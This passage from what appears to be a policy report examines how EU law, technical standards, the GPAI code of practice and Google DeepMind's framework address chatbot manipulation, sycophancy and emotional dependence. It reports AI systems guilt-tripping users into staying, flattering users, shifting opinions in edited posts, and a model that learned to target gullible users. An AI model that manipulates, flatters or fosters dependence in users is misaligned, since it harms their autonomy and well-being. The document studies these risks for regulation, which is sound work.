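Here $\lambda$ is the weight people give to their original view, and $m$ is how much of an opinion survives the edit. If $m$ is 0.8, the network multiplies the bias by about 1.6 when $\lambda$ is 0.3 and by about 3.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the eventual change was up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

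A platform can also introduce a bias through its own instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X in which the model Grok explains other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the author's position much more often when the post was against abortion. The difference came largely from X's published instruction that Grok challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

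The network results come from simulations, so no real person's opinion changed. If the effect is real, it would be hard to address with a rule based on significant harm to individuals, because each person would see only a slightly altered post. The researchers conclude that such biases are probably legal in the EU.

### Loneliness and dependence

Companion chatbots seem to help some lonely people. *CoMPASS* cites two studies, from 2025 and 2026, in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. De Freitas, whose team criticised the apps' goodbyes, had earlier found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness because users feel heard.

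*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial that assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Daily use of a companion evidently does not make most people dependent within three weeks.

But averages can hide harm to some users. According to *CoMPASS*, several studies, including a long randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, report that companion use is associated with greater loneliness on average and that emotional dependence deepens in a subgroup of users. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but had more problematic patterns of use. A survey that measured only loneliness would count these people as successes.

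*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest of the recent studies, followed users of Character.AI for about a year. People who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. This is close to the evidence that a law on dependence would require, since it concerns both harm and the displacement of other parts of life. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey, although the researchers corrected for this statistically. They also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so some other change in people's lives may explain part of the result.

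*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses conversations with companion chatbots to show how dependence can develop. Participants confided problems, received sympathy and came back with more. One wrote to a chatbot that "it feels like I have no one else". Emotional dependence was among the problems that most often appeared alongside harmful behaviour by the chatbot. The study cannot show whether the chatbot isolated these people or they turned to it because they were already isolated.

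Companies can also hurt dependent users by changing the product. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after a new policy or technical change abruptly altered or ended their relationship with the chatbot. A law that forced companies to remove emotional features overnight could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

This research provides stronger evidence on duration and harm than the persuasion experiments do. Its evidence on cause is weaker, and it rarely identifies a particular technique. To show that a technique such as guilt-tripping makes users unhappy, an authority would need evidence linking the two in the same product, rather than a study of guilt-tripping on one app and a study of unhappiness on another.

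### Flattery and personal advice

*Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days. People whose model remembered earlier conversations or had survey information about them sought advice and shared information differently from the rest. Such changes could be the first step towards the reliance in Case 3, where an assistant flatters a user who gradually lets it make decisions about work, money and family, but the experiment was too short to test this.

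In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a contested social or political topic. The model was sycophantic in nearly all of them. Its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but not whether they changed their opinions.

This null result does not show that the assistant in Case 3 is harmless. Flattery usually supports what a user already thinks, so a test for changed opinions is likely to miss flattery's main effect. The user in Case 3 becomes more confident in their plans and stops consulting other people. To detect that, researchers would have to follow real users for months, record which decisions they made themselves, whom else they asked and how the decisions turned out, and compare them with users of a less flattering assistant. A developer could run such a trial more easily than anyone else because it controls the model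 and stores the conversations.

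## What standards bodies have written on influence and autonomy, 2017 to 2026

The AI Act gives developers no test for whether a chatbot flatters people or makes them dependent. Such technical detail usually comes from standards bodies, where engineers, company staff, academics and officials agree on a common document. One such body took up influence by software in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Nearly all the standards bodies' documents on this subject are voluntary, but some now deal directly with sycophancy and emotional dependence, which the Act's ban on manipulation does not mention.

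### The unfinished standard on nudging

On 15 June 2017, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, approved a project called P7008. The project's authorisation form, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions.

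IEEE's definition of a nudge is much broader than the usual one. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, hold that a nudge should leave all of a person's options open and be for that person's good. IEEE's definition has neither condition. It includes a chatbot openly pleading with a user to stay, which definitions of manipulation based on secrecy leave out, but it also includes compliments and ordinary advertisements. A company can use a definition this broad to decide what to examine, but not what to avoid. The word "designed" is also a weakness, because a model can pick up a technique in training that nobody designed.

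The working group planned to finish by August 2019 but did not. A later description of the project, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, is more practical. The standard would give organisations processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". It would also require them to produce specific documents as evidence that they had taken adequate steps against harm. Those documents could help authorities enforcing the AI Act, who must judge whether a company took appropriate precautions. Unlike the earlier description, this one also covers influence that nobody designed, but a company might argue that the word "subtle" excludes a chatbot that openly begs its user to stay.

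*Wanted*, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's call for new members of the working group, says these systems may choose whom to nudge, customise their methods and learn from what works. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did all of this when it singled out gullible users. The finished standard is meant to protect "informed, non-coerced choice" and have designers check the effects of nudges after release.

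Catalogues disagree about whether P7008 has been published. StandICT.eu's *P7008* gives its status as "Published" but leaves the publication date blank. That status is almost certainly wrong, because IEEE's own page still shows an active project with a draft. AI Standards Hub's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* listed it as "pre-draft" in July 2024. P7008 is also not among the new standards that IEEE SA (2026), the association's standards arm, approved in May and June. So after more than nine years, companies still have no P7008 standard to follow.

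A 2024 paper by Nallur and colleagues gives some idea of what such a standard might contain, since Nallur has worked on P7008. They propose four principles for software that nudges people:

- The nudge must bring the person a distinct and measurable benefit.
- The person must always be able to avoid or refuse it, without any "artificial penalties".
- The outcome must not be unjust or unfair.
- The person, and anyone acting as their guardian, must be able to see that the software is nudging them.

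Designers would apply these principles by answering questions at each stage of development. In the paper's example, an electronic wallet that recommends investments, they would have to ask who decides how much risk suits a user who knows little about finance, whether frequent prompts amount to harassment, and whether someone who once accepted nudging by default knows how to withdraw consent. These are good questions, but the method depends on designers answering them honestly.

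The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are writing their own standard on nudging, ISO/IEC 25029. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* describes the draft as containing definitions, use cases, guidelines, requirements and "key indicators". According to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, the text qualified for registration as a draft international standard in April 2026. National members are now commenting on it, and it may well be published before P7008.

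### Software that seems to care

IEEE has made more progress on "emulated empathy", its term for software appearing to understand people's feelings. Bakir and McStay (2024), in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, distinguish two kinds of empathy. Weak empathy means reading people's states and responding to them, which software can do. Strong empathy adds fellow-feeling and responsibility towards the other person. Software emulates empathy when it uses the weak kind to appear to have the strong kind.

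On this account, a companion chatbot that writes "I missed you today" is deceptive even if the user knows it is software, because it signals a feeling it lacks. Bakir and McStay nevertheless think such deception can be acceptable, as long as it does not violate trust, loyalty or the duty to act in the user's interest. They define deception as misleading others into believing something the deceiver does not believe. This definition is hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what a model believes, if anything. A definition based on the user's false belief avoids this problem.

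IEEE published its first standard on the subject in June 2024, five years after it approved the project. The *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014, covers systems from development to withdrawal and aims to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. Its working group describes its subject as technology that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and cognitive states. *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), an article published in *Technology and Society* during the drafting period, describes firm requirements and self-assessment tools for developers.

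IEEE 7014 is mainly about narrow systems that infer emotions from faces and voices, according to Bakir and McStay, so IEEE began an extension for general-purpose AI in March 2024. It approved the extension, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy*, in February 2026 and published it in June. Many web pages still call it P7014.1, where the P stands for "project". The extension applies to general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, personal AIs, co-pilots, agents or assistants. It should therefore cover both ChatGPT and Replika, whether or not they count as companion chatbots.

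IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, which in IEEE's terminology describes what the association considers good practice. A company that adopts it therefore still has some latitude, whereas anyone claiming to comply with an IEEE standard must meet its requirements.

Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarizes the document. The lab's director, Andrew McStay, chaired the working group. About 70 people wrote the document's 29 recommendations, which cover manipulation, emotional dependency, sycophancy, children, mental health crises and chatbots that imitate the dead. Under the recommendations, developers should not exploit emotion through manipulation, flattery or engagement tricks. They should design for well-being instead of time spent in the app, and be open about the product being a machine.

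In a 2024 interview with IEEE, McStay went further than the usual advice about disclosure, saying that AI should never pretend to care when the real purpose is to obtain personal data or pursue an ulterior goal. He added that perhaps the most important concern is whose interests an AI partner is acting for. Users can't learn this from a label that identifies the partner as a machine.

### Management systems and impact assessments

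More companies probably know the standards that cover AI of any kind. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits a company uses to control its work on AI. The company must assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. The accompanying guidance suggests considering health, finances and human rights, among other things, so a careful assessor could include users' lost sleep or expensive purchases.

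An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how a particular chatbot behaves. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could assess the risk that its chatbot will guilt-trip users, accept that risk, document the decision and keep its certificate.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. It covers when to do one, whom to consider and what to record, and it includes foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. This helps with general-purpose assistants, because a company that markets one for office work can easily foresee that people will also confide in it. But the document sets no requirements, so auditors cannot certify compliance with it.

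In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile that applies its voluntary framework for managing AI risks to generative AI. One of the 12 risks it lists, "human-AI configuration", includes inappropriately treating a system as human, relying on it too much and becoming emotionally entangled with it. NIST suggests that organisations involve users in testing, including in ethically sensitive situations, and keep monitoring how people and systems work together.

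The description in NIST's profile fits dependence on a chatbot quite well and does not require proof of manipulation. But NIST does not specify how much reliance is too much, so two companies could monitor the same behaviour, disagree about whether it is a problem, and both be following the profile.

### The European standards for the AI Act

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them. The standards can become harmonised standards, in which case a product that complies with them is presumed to meet the law's requirements.

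The Commission asked for standards for high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes many systems used in areas such as recruitment and education, as well as safety components of certain products. The request covered subjects including risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Two of the drafts are relevant to human autonomy. One, on risk management, deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include manipulation. The other covers human oversight, which the Act requires so that people can understand a high-risk system, override it and avoid relying on it too much. The overseer is typically someone like a recruiter who checks a computer's ranking of job applicants, and the oversight rules were not written for people who ask an assistant for personal advice, such as whether to leave their spouse.

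CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the emergency measures that followed in October. If a draft passes its public consultation, CEN and CENELEC may now publish it without the usual final vote. They also asked the committee to set up small drafting groups of experts already active in it.

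The first finished standard appeared in October 2026, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to make sure it complies with the Act. The other requested standards are still in development.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems, citing the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. For systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruitment, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay did not affect the ban on manipulation, which never depended on a standard.

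### Why no harmonised standard covers the ban on manipulation

Under the AI Act, following a standard can create a presumption of compliance in only two areas, the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations on general-purpose models. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5, is in neither. So even if JTC 21 wrote a good standard on manipulative chatbots, following it would not create a presumption under the Act that a chatbot was lawful.

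The standards on high-risk systems will not help most chatbot users, even indirectly. A chatbot may be high-risk if it evaluates students, for example, or forms part of certain medical devices, but not merely because people grow attached to it or ask it for advice. A companion app that somebody uses at home will usually be outside the category.

Standards for general-purpose models might eventually also cover manipulation, because developers of the most capable models must reduce systemic risks. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The July 2026 amendments confirm that following such a code does not create a presumption of compliance.

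JTC 21 had little room to take up manipulation on its own initiative. According to ETUC, in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC paused the registration of new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the committee has dealt with the comments on the requested standards. The European version of the ISO nudging standard is already listed, but a catalogue entry for it, ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives "None" under related directives or regulations.

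The lack of a presumption helps users because the authority can start from what the chatbot did. With a presumption, a company that had followed every step of a weak standard could present its certificate as evidence that it had not manipulated anyone, and the authority would have to rebut it. But under the present rules, companies that want to comply have only the Commission's guidelines and examples to go by.

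### The standards compared

In the table, a measurable limit means a number or test result above which a chatbot would fail. The last row refers to the European standards the Commission requested.

| Document | Influence it covers | What a company does | Measurable limit | Certification | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE P7008 (draft) | Adaptive influence by subtle means | Follows set processes and keeps documents as evidence | None published | None | None |
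| IEEE 7014 | Technology that reads or simulates emotions | Meets ethical requirements and assesses itself | None stated | Not required | Voluntary |
| IEEE 7014.1 | Emulated empathy, including manipulation, dependency and sycophancy | Applies 29 recommendations over the product's life | None stated | Not required, though companies can audit against it | Voluntary, possible evidence of good practice |
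| ISO/IEC 25029 (draft) | Digital nudges that AI enhances | Follows guidelines and requirements for responsible design | "Key indicators", still in draft | None yet | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No specific definition | Runs a management system and assesses impacts | None, the company sets its own criteria | Yes, of the management system | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No specific definition | Follows guidance on impact assessments | None | No | Voluntary |
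| NIST profile | Over-reliance, treating AI as human, emotional entanglement | Chooses from suggested actions | None | No | Voluntary |
| JTC 21 standards | No specific definition, but risks to fundamental rights | Manages risks and provides for human oversight | None for manipulation | An outside body checks some high-risk systems | Presumption for high-risk requirements, none for Article 5 |

### The three test cases under the standards

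IEEE 7014.1 fits Case 1, the companion chatbot that says it will be hurt if the user leaves, better than any of the laws discussed so far. The standard recommends against engagement tricks, which plainly include guilt trips that keep people in an app, whether or not the user loses sleep as a result. The principles of Nallur and colleagues lead to the same result, because a chatbot that acts hurt whenever its user says goodnight attaches an artificial penalty to leaving.

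There is still no pass-or-fail test for manipulation by chatbots. A standards body could create one by adopting the method De Freitas and colleagues used to audit how companion apps reply when users say goodbye, and setting a maximum rate of manipulative replies. One of the apps they audited produced no manipulative replies, so a strict limit would be technically achievable.

In Case 2, an assistant uses someone's anxiety to sell them an expensive health product. The IEEE recommendations on intimate data and on acting in the user's interest both apply. McStay's objection to pretended care with an ulterior goal fits the case almost exactly. The principle of measurable benefit is harder to apply, because if the product relieves anxiety, the merchant could claim to meet that principle even while hiding how the assistant chose its pitch.

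The older consumer laws and the AI Act are hardest to apply to Case 3, in which an assistant flatters a user who gradually hands over decisions about work, money and family. IEEE 7014.1 covers sycophancy by name. The over-reliance risk described by NIST covers the gradual loss of independent judgement. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 should identify both, since developers have known about them for years. None of these documents requires proof of intention, a changed decision or significant harm. They can be this broad because a company that ignores them faces no penalty.

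IEEE 7014.1 recommends protecting children through product design. This recommendation is most useful in Case 3, where the user is 15 and their reliance on an assistant might otherwise look like ordinary use.

A voluntary standard could also influence how courts apply binding law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires professional diligence, and under the AI Act guidelines it matters whether a company took appropriate precautions. The Emotional AI Lab recommends IEEE 7014.1 to courts as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. If courts used it that way, a company that never tested for dependence would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it to do so.

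This argument is weaker if few companies follow the recommendations, because the Directive measures diligence partly by honest market practice. A defendant can then argue that the recommendations are an aspiration, not the norm. The argument is also limited because the document has been public only since June 2026. And a company could use the document in its own defence, by producing records of all 29 recommendations to show that it took precautions. A judge should ask what the chatbot did before giving those records much weight.

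### Are standards a good way to protect users?

Legislators cannot easily write instructions for engineers. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, point out that an engineer can know that human oversight matters without knowing who should oversee a system or when. They cite a survey in which practitioners had particular trouble turning ethical requirements into design measures. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy*, an article on emotion recognition, likewise argues that standards can give detailed guidance that legislation lacks.

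In practice, the guidance can be less detailed than this argument suggests. Among the concrete measures Prégent and Grinbaum propose is addressing "unacceptable manipulative practices" through corrective actions, design changes or restrictions on use. An engineer would still have to work out which practices are unacceptable, and laws and philosophers differ on that. Sample test conversations, correctly labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, would probably help more.

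Supporters also say that standards can keep up with technology. IEEE 7014.1 supports this claim, since IEEE approved it less than two years after starting the project, whereas the AI Act took three. P7008 and the European standards are evidence against the claim. IEEE 7014.1 probably benefited from having a narrower subject and from making recommendations, which people can agree on more easily than requirements that will have legal force.

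The main objection is that the standards are voluntary. A company that earns more when people stay online has the least reason to adopt a recommendation against engagement tricks, so the standards may mostly influence companies that were already careful. In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) argues for combining standards with regulatory safeguards.

Critics also worry that companies will treat ethics as a list of boxes to tick. Prégent and Grinbaum respond by having people discuss their checklist in groups and decide which problems matter most. That may work in a three-hour training session, but a product team with a release date has less time and less freedom to disagree. Requiring OpenAI to document its process for the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have put the expert testers' doubts on record without stopping the release, whereas a limit on sycophancy might have stopped it.

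Paywalls are less of a problem for chatbot standards than for most technology standards. Standards bodies usually sell their documents, and a reseller charges $84 for the 55-page IEEE 7014.1. But IEEE also lets people read both of its empathy standards for free, so users, journalists and small developers can check what companies should be doing. ISO standards generally cost money, which makes it harder for users to find out what a company's certificate means.

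Industry influence is a more serious problem. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews, public documents and social media to find out who writes the European AI standards. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports the investigation's finding that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21 represented companies or consultancies, while 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society. These figures don't show whose arguments prevail. The committee needs people who know how the systems work, and many of them work for companies. But those companies have a direct conflict of interest on manipulation, because a strict limit could reduce the time customers spend with their products.

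Even IEEE, where people volunteer as individuals, has trouble with representation. McStay said in his interview that time zones keep people in some parts of the world out of meetings, and he proposed letting members vote without attending. The emergency measures at JTC 21 may make representation worse, because drafting groups made up of already active participants favour organisations that could afford to take part from the beginning.

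Outsiders also have trouble finding out who wrote what in a standard. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation and part of a code of conduct that binds all participants. The Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It objected that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or the minutes of meetings, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2025 and called on the Commission to improve transparency on 27 November 2026, as her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Published names and minutes would help outsiders see who had weakened a requirement,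 but they would not give consumer groups the money or staff to sit on the committee.

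## The EU code of practice for large models and the developers' own rules, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act also imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models, the trained programs that products such as ChatGPT run on. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them and reduce their systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. No harmonised standard covers these duties, so a voluntary code of practice explains how to fulfil them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

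Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, deals with manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it, along with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation".

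### Which companies the code covers

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could soon pass the threshold and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

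A company whose companion app runs on another company's model usually has no duties under this part of the Act, although the model's developer does. If the model is small, possibly nobody does. This gap matters because the model that learned to target gullible users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues was small.

The Commission's list names 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The makers of Replika and Character.AI are not on it. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) points out that the company must still comply with the Act. Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show this another way.

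### Does the definition cover harm to one user?

The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model makes it possible to distort people's behaviour or beliefs in a "strategic" way, by influencing large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives particular weight to conversations with several exchanges and to influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

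This definition covers manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so harm to one ordinary user does not meet it. But a chatbot can manipulate a large population through separate conversations. If ChatGPT's search function manipulated only the most susceptible 2% of its EU users, it would affect about 3.2 million people. It would be strange to exclude manipulation on that scale just because each person was in a separate conversation.

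The word "strategic" is a bigger obstacle because it suggests a plan, and a company could say that it had none and that its model merely picked up a habit in training. But the code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of systemic risk, and it tells signatories to interpret each commitment in light of its purpose. A developer that tested only for deliberate misuse by others would be reading the code too narrowly.

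Tsirtsis and colleagues, who found that models shift the opinions in posts they edit, doubt that this bias counts as a systemic risk under the Act. The Act's examples include illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation, and a slanted edit may not fit any of these. The code's definition looks broader because it includes persuasion, which can rely entirely on true statements. X's instruction that Grok challenge "mainstream narratives" might fall under this definition, since X chose the instruction and many people see the results. X could reply that it did not intend to change anyone's view of abortion.

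The code could also cover emotional dependence as a systemic risk beyond the four it names. Signatories must look for such risks, and the code gives risks to public mental health as an example. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Dependence on chatbots can spread at scale, but people became attached to companion chatbots that used much weaker models, so a developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The best reply is probably that better memory and more convincing conversation make dependence more likely. The code treats a risk that grows with capability as more likely to be systemic.

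The rules on serious incidents apply even when only one person is harmed. If a signatory's model contributed to someone's death, even indirectly, the company must report this to the AI Office within 10 days of learning or reasonably suspecting that the model was involved. For serious harm to a person's physical or mental health, it has 15 days. The company must also investigate which of the model's outputs led to the harm and what produced them. These reports could give the AI Office evidence that no user could collect, but companies have to report only after someone has been seriously harmed.

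### What a signatory has to do

For each new model that carries systemic risk, a signatory follows roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the risks, including the four named ones, and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
2. It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits it has set. For manipulation, these must be measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The company must also leave a safety margin.
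4. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model where necessary, and assesses the risk again.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

Step 3 leaves the most important decision to the company, because the code doesn't specify how persuasive a model may be or how often it may use guilt or flattery. A company could choose a tier such as "more persuasive than expert human debaters", but models in the 2026 experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had already reached that tier. The company would then have to explain why the risk was still acceptable and define a higher tier.

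Companies also have to decide which scenarios to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories and the AI Office discussed this in March 2026, including manipulation through chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy asked for the list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting. That would make the tests more specific, but a company that tested only election scenarios would learn little about how its model responds to lonely users.

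Testing before release is not enough for harms that take months to develop, so the code requires companies to monitor their models in use, and to do so inside their own products if they have any. Possible methods include collecting user feedback and analysing conversations in ways that protect privacy. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release tests at a meeting on 17 July 2026.

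Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to repeat the experiment by Williams and colleagues with simulated vulnerable users. But the access does not cover real users' conversations, so the evaluator would still not know how many people had been affected.

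### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the Act's ban on manipulation is more than twice as high.

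The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. This may be a sensible way to improve tests that are still imperfect, but it also means that a company could change how it handles manipulation without the public learning that there had been a problem.

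### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Large developers also publish their own frameworks for severe risks. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024, before the code existed. It added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this risk, including studies with people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

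Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could cause severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. This must also result in additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

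Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to this level. If a result crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and plan a response. If a model reaches the level, Google must develop safeguards, such as further safety training and monitoring for misuse. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must agree before Google releases the model to the public.

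The threshold is high, and most harm to individual users would fall below it. Google has created lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm from some other risks, though not from manipulation. The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a hostile person or group uses the model against others. A model that learns by itself to plead with lonely users does not fit that description well.

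Another limitation is that the level measures only a model's ability to manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends measuring both how effective a model's manipulation is and how often the model attempts it. A model that often tries to manipulate people but rarely succeeds could stay below the critical level, even if its few successes hurt someone.

Google labels this level of its framework "exploratory" and warns that it may change significantly. Google does not specify how large a change in beliefs counts as "substantial", so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model has reached the level. The code requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask Google for the figures behind the term.

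The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach the level. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) covered this change in September. The protection could keep a highly manipulative model away from criminals, but it would not help someone using Google's own app.

### Rules that tell a model how to behave

A risk framework helps a company decide whether to release a model. Developers also write rules, often called a model specification, for how the model should treat people, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These rules could address ordinary flattery and dependence, which rarely reach the scale that risk frameworks deal with.

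The code requires signatories to include a specification in the report they send to the AI Office. The specification must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. Signatories must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything.

System prompts matter because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour with a few words, as X did with Grok. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking whether a company has supplied the prompts for all its products that use the model. It also suggests comparing the supplied prompts with those outsiders have extracted, in case the company submitted one version and uses another.

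The code requires a company to describe its model's intended behaviour in a specification, but it does not set out what the specification should contain on manipulation, flattery or dependence. A company could meet the requirement by writing that its model should be warm and keep people talking. The AI Office could object only if that behaviour created a systemic risk or broke another rule.

A good specification does not guarantee good behaviour either. Reading OpenAI's instructions for GPT-4o would probably not have revealed the flattery that the model had picked up in training. A specification is still useful as a standard to test the model against. If a company promises that its assistant won't flatter users and tests show that it does, an authority can at least point to the broken promise. A consumer regulator might even treat the promise as a misleading claim, but it would have to show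 that the promise was likely to influence customers, few of whom read such documents.

### The three test cases under the code and Google's framework

In Case 1, a companion chatbot tells its user every night that it will be hurt if they leave. The code would apply only if the chatbot ran on one of the most advanced models. Even then, the AI Office would need evidence that the same behaviour affected a large population, and the company could reply that small models produce guilt trips just as easily. The company would have to report the user's lost sleep only if it became serious harm to their health. The case is even less likely to reach Google's critical level, because nothing in it suggests harm at severe scale.

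The code is more useful in Case 2, where an assistant uses what a person confided about their anxiety to sell them a health product. Personalised targeting is part of the definition of harmful manipulation, and an operator that did this to millions of users would nearly meet that definition. If the operator also developed the model and put the sales instruction in the system prompt, the instruction should appear in its report to the AI Office. Using health data without consent might also count as a reportable incident, because the code covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

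Case 3, in which an assistant flatters a user who gradually hands over decisions about work, money and family, fits part of the definition well, because the influence builds up over many exchanges without the user noticing. But nobody planned it, and it is unclear whether the risk is specific to advanced models. Monitoring might also miss it if the company relies on feedback from users, because this user will report that everything is fine.

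The code could still help in Case 3 when a developer changes its model. If further training alters the model's tendencies enough to undermine the developer's earlier argument that the risks are acceptable, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. An update like the one to GPT-4o could trigger this duty, but only if the developer had already treated sycophancy as part of a systemic risk.

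The code gives children little protection beyond what it gives adults. It mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, which might include age, and suggests research on how models affect vulnerable groups. It sets no lower threshold for children and does not require companies to find out which users are children.

### Can developers act faster than the law?

Developers can fix a product faster than legislators can regulate it. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while legislators needed years to agree on the AI Act. Only OpenAI could have acted so quickly, because it controlled the model and could see how people were using it. Google revised its framework three times in less than two years.

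The record on manipulation is less impressive. The EU's code named manipulation as a risk in July 2025, and Google added its own threshold for it two months later. Google had signed the code, which requires a measurable tier for each named risk, so the code may well have prompted this. But Google also told Axios that it was continuing to track the capability, so it might have added a threshold anyway.

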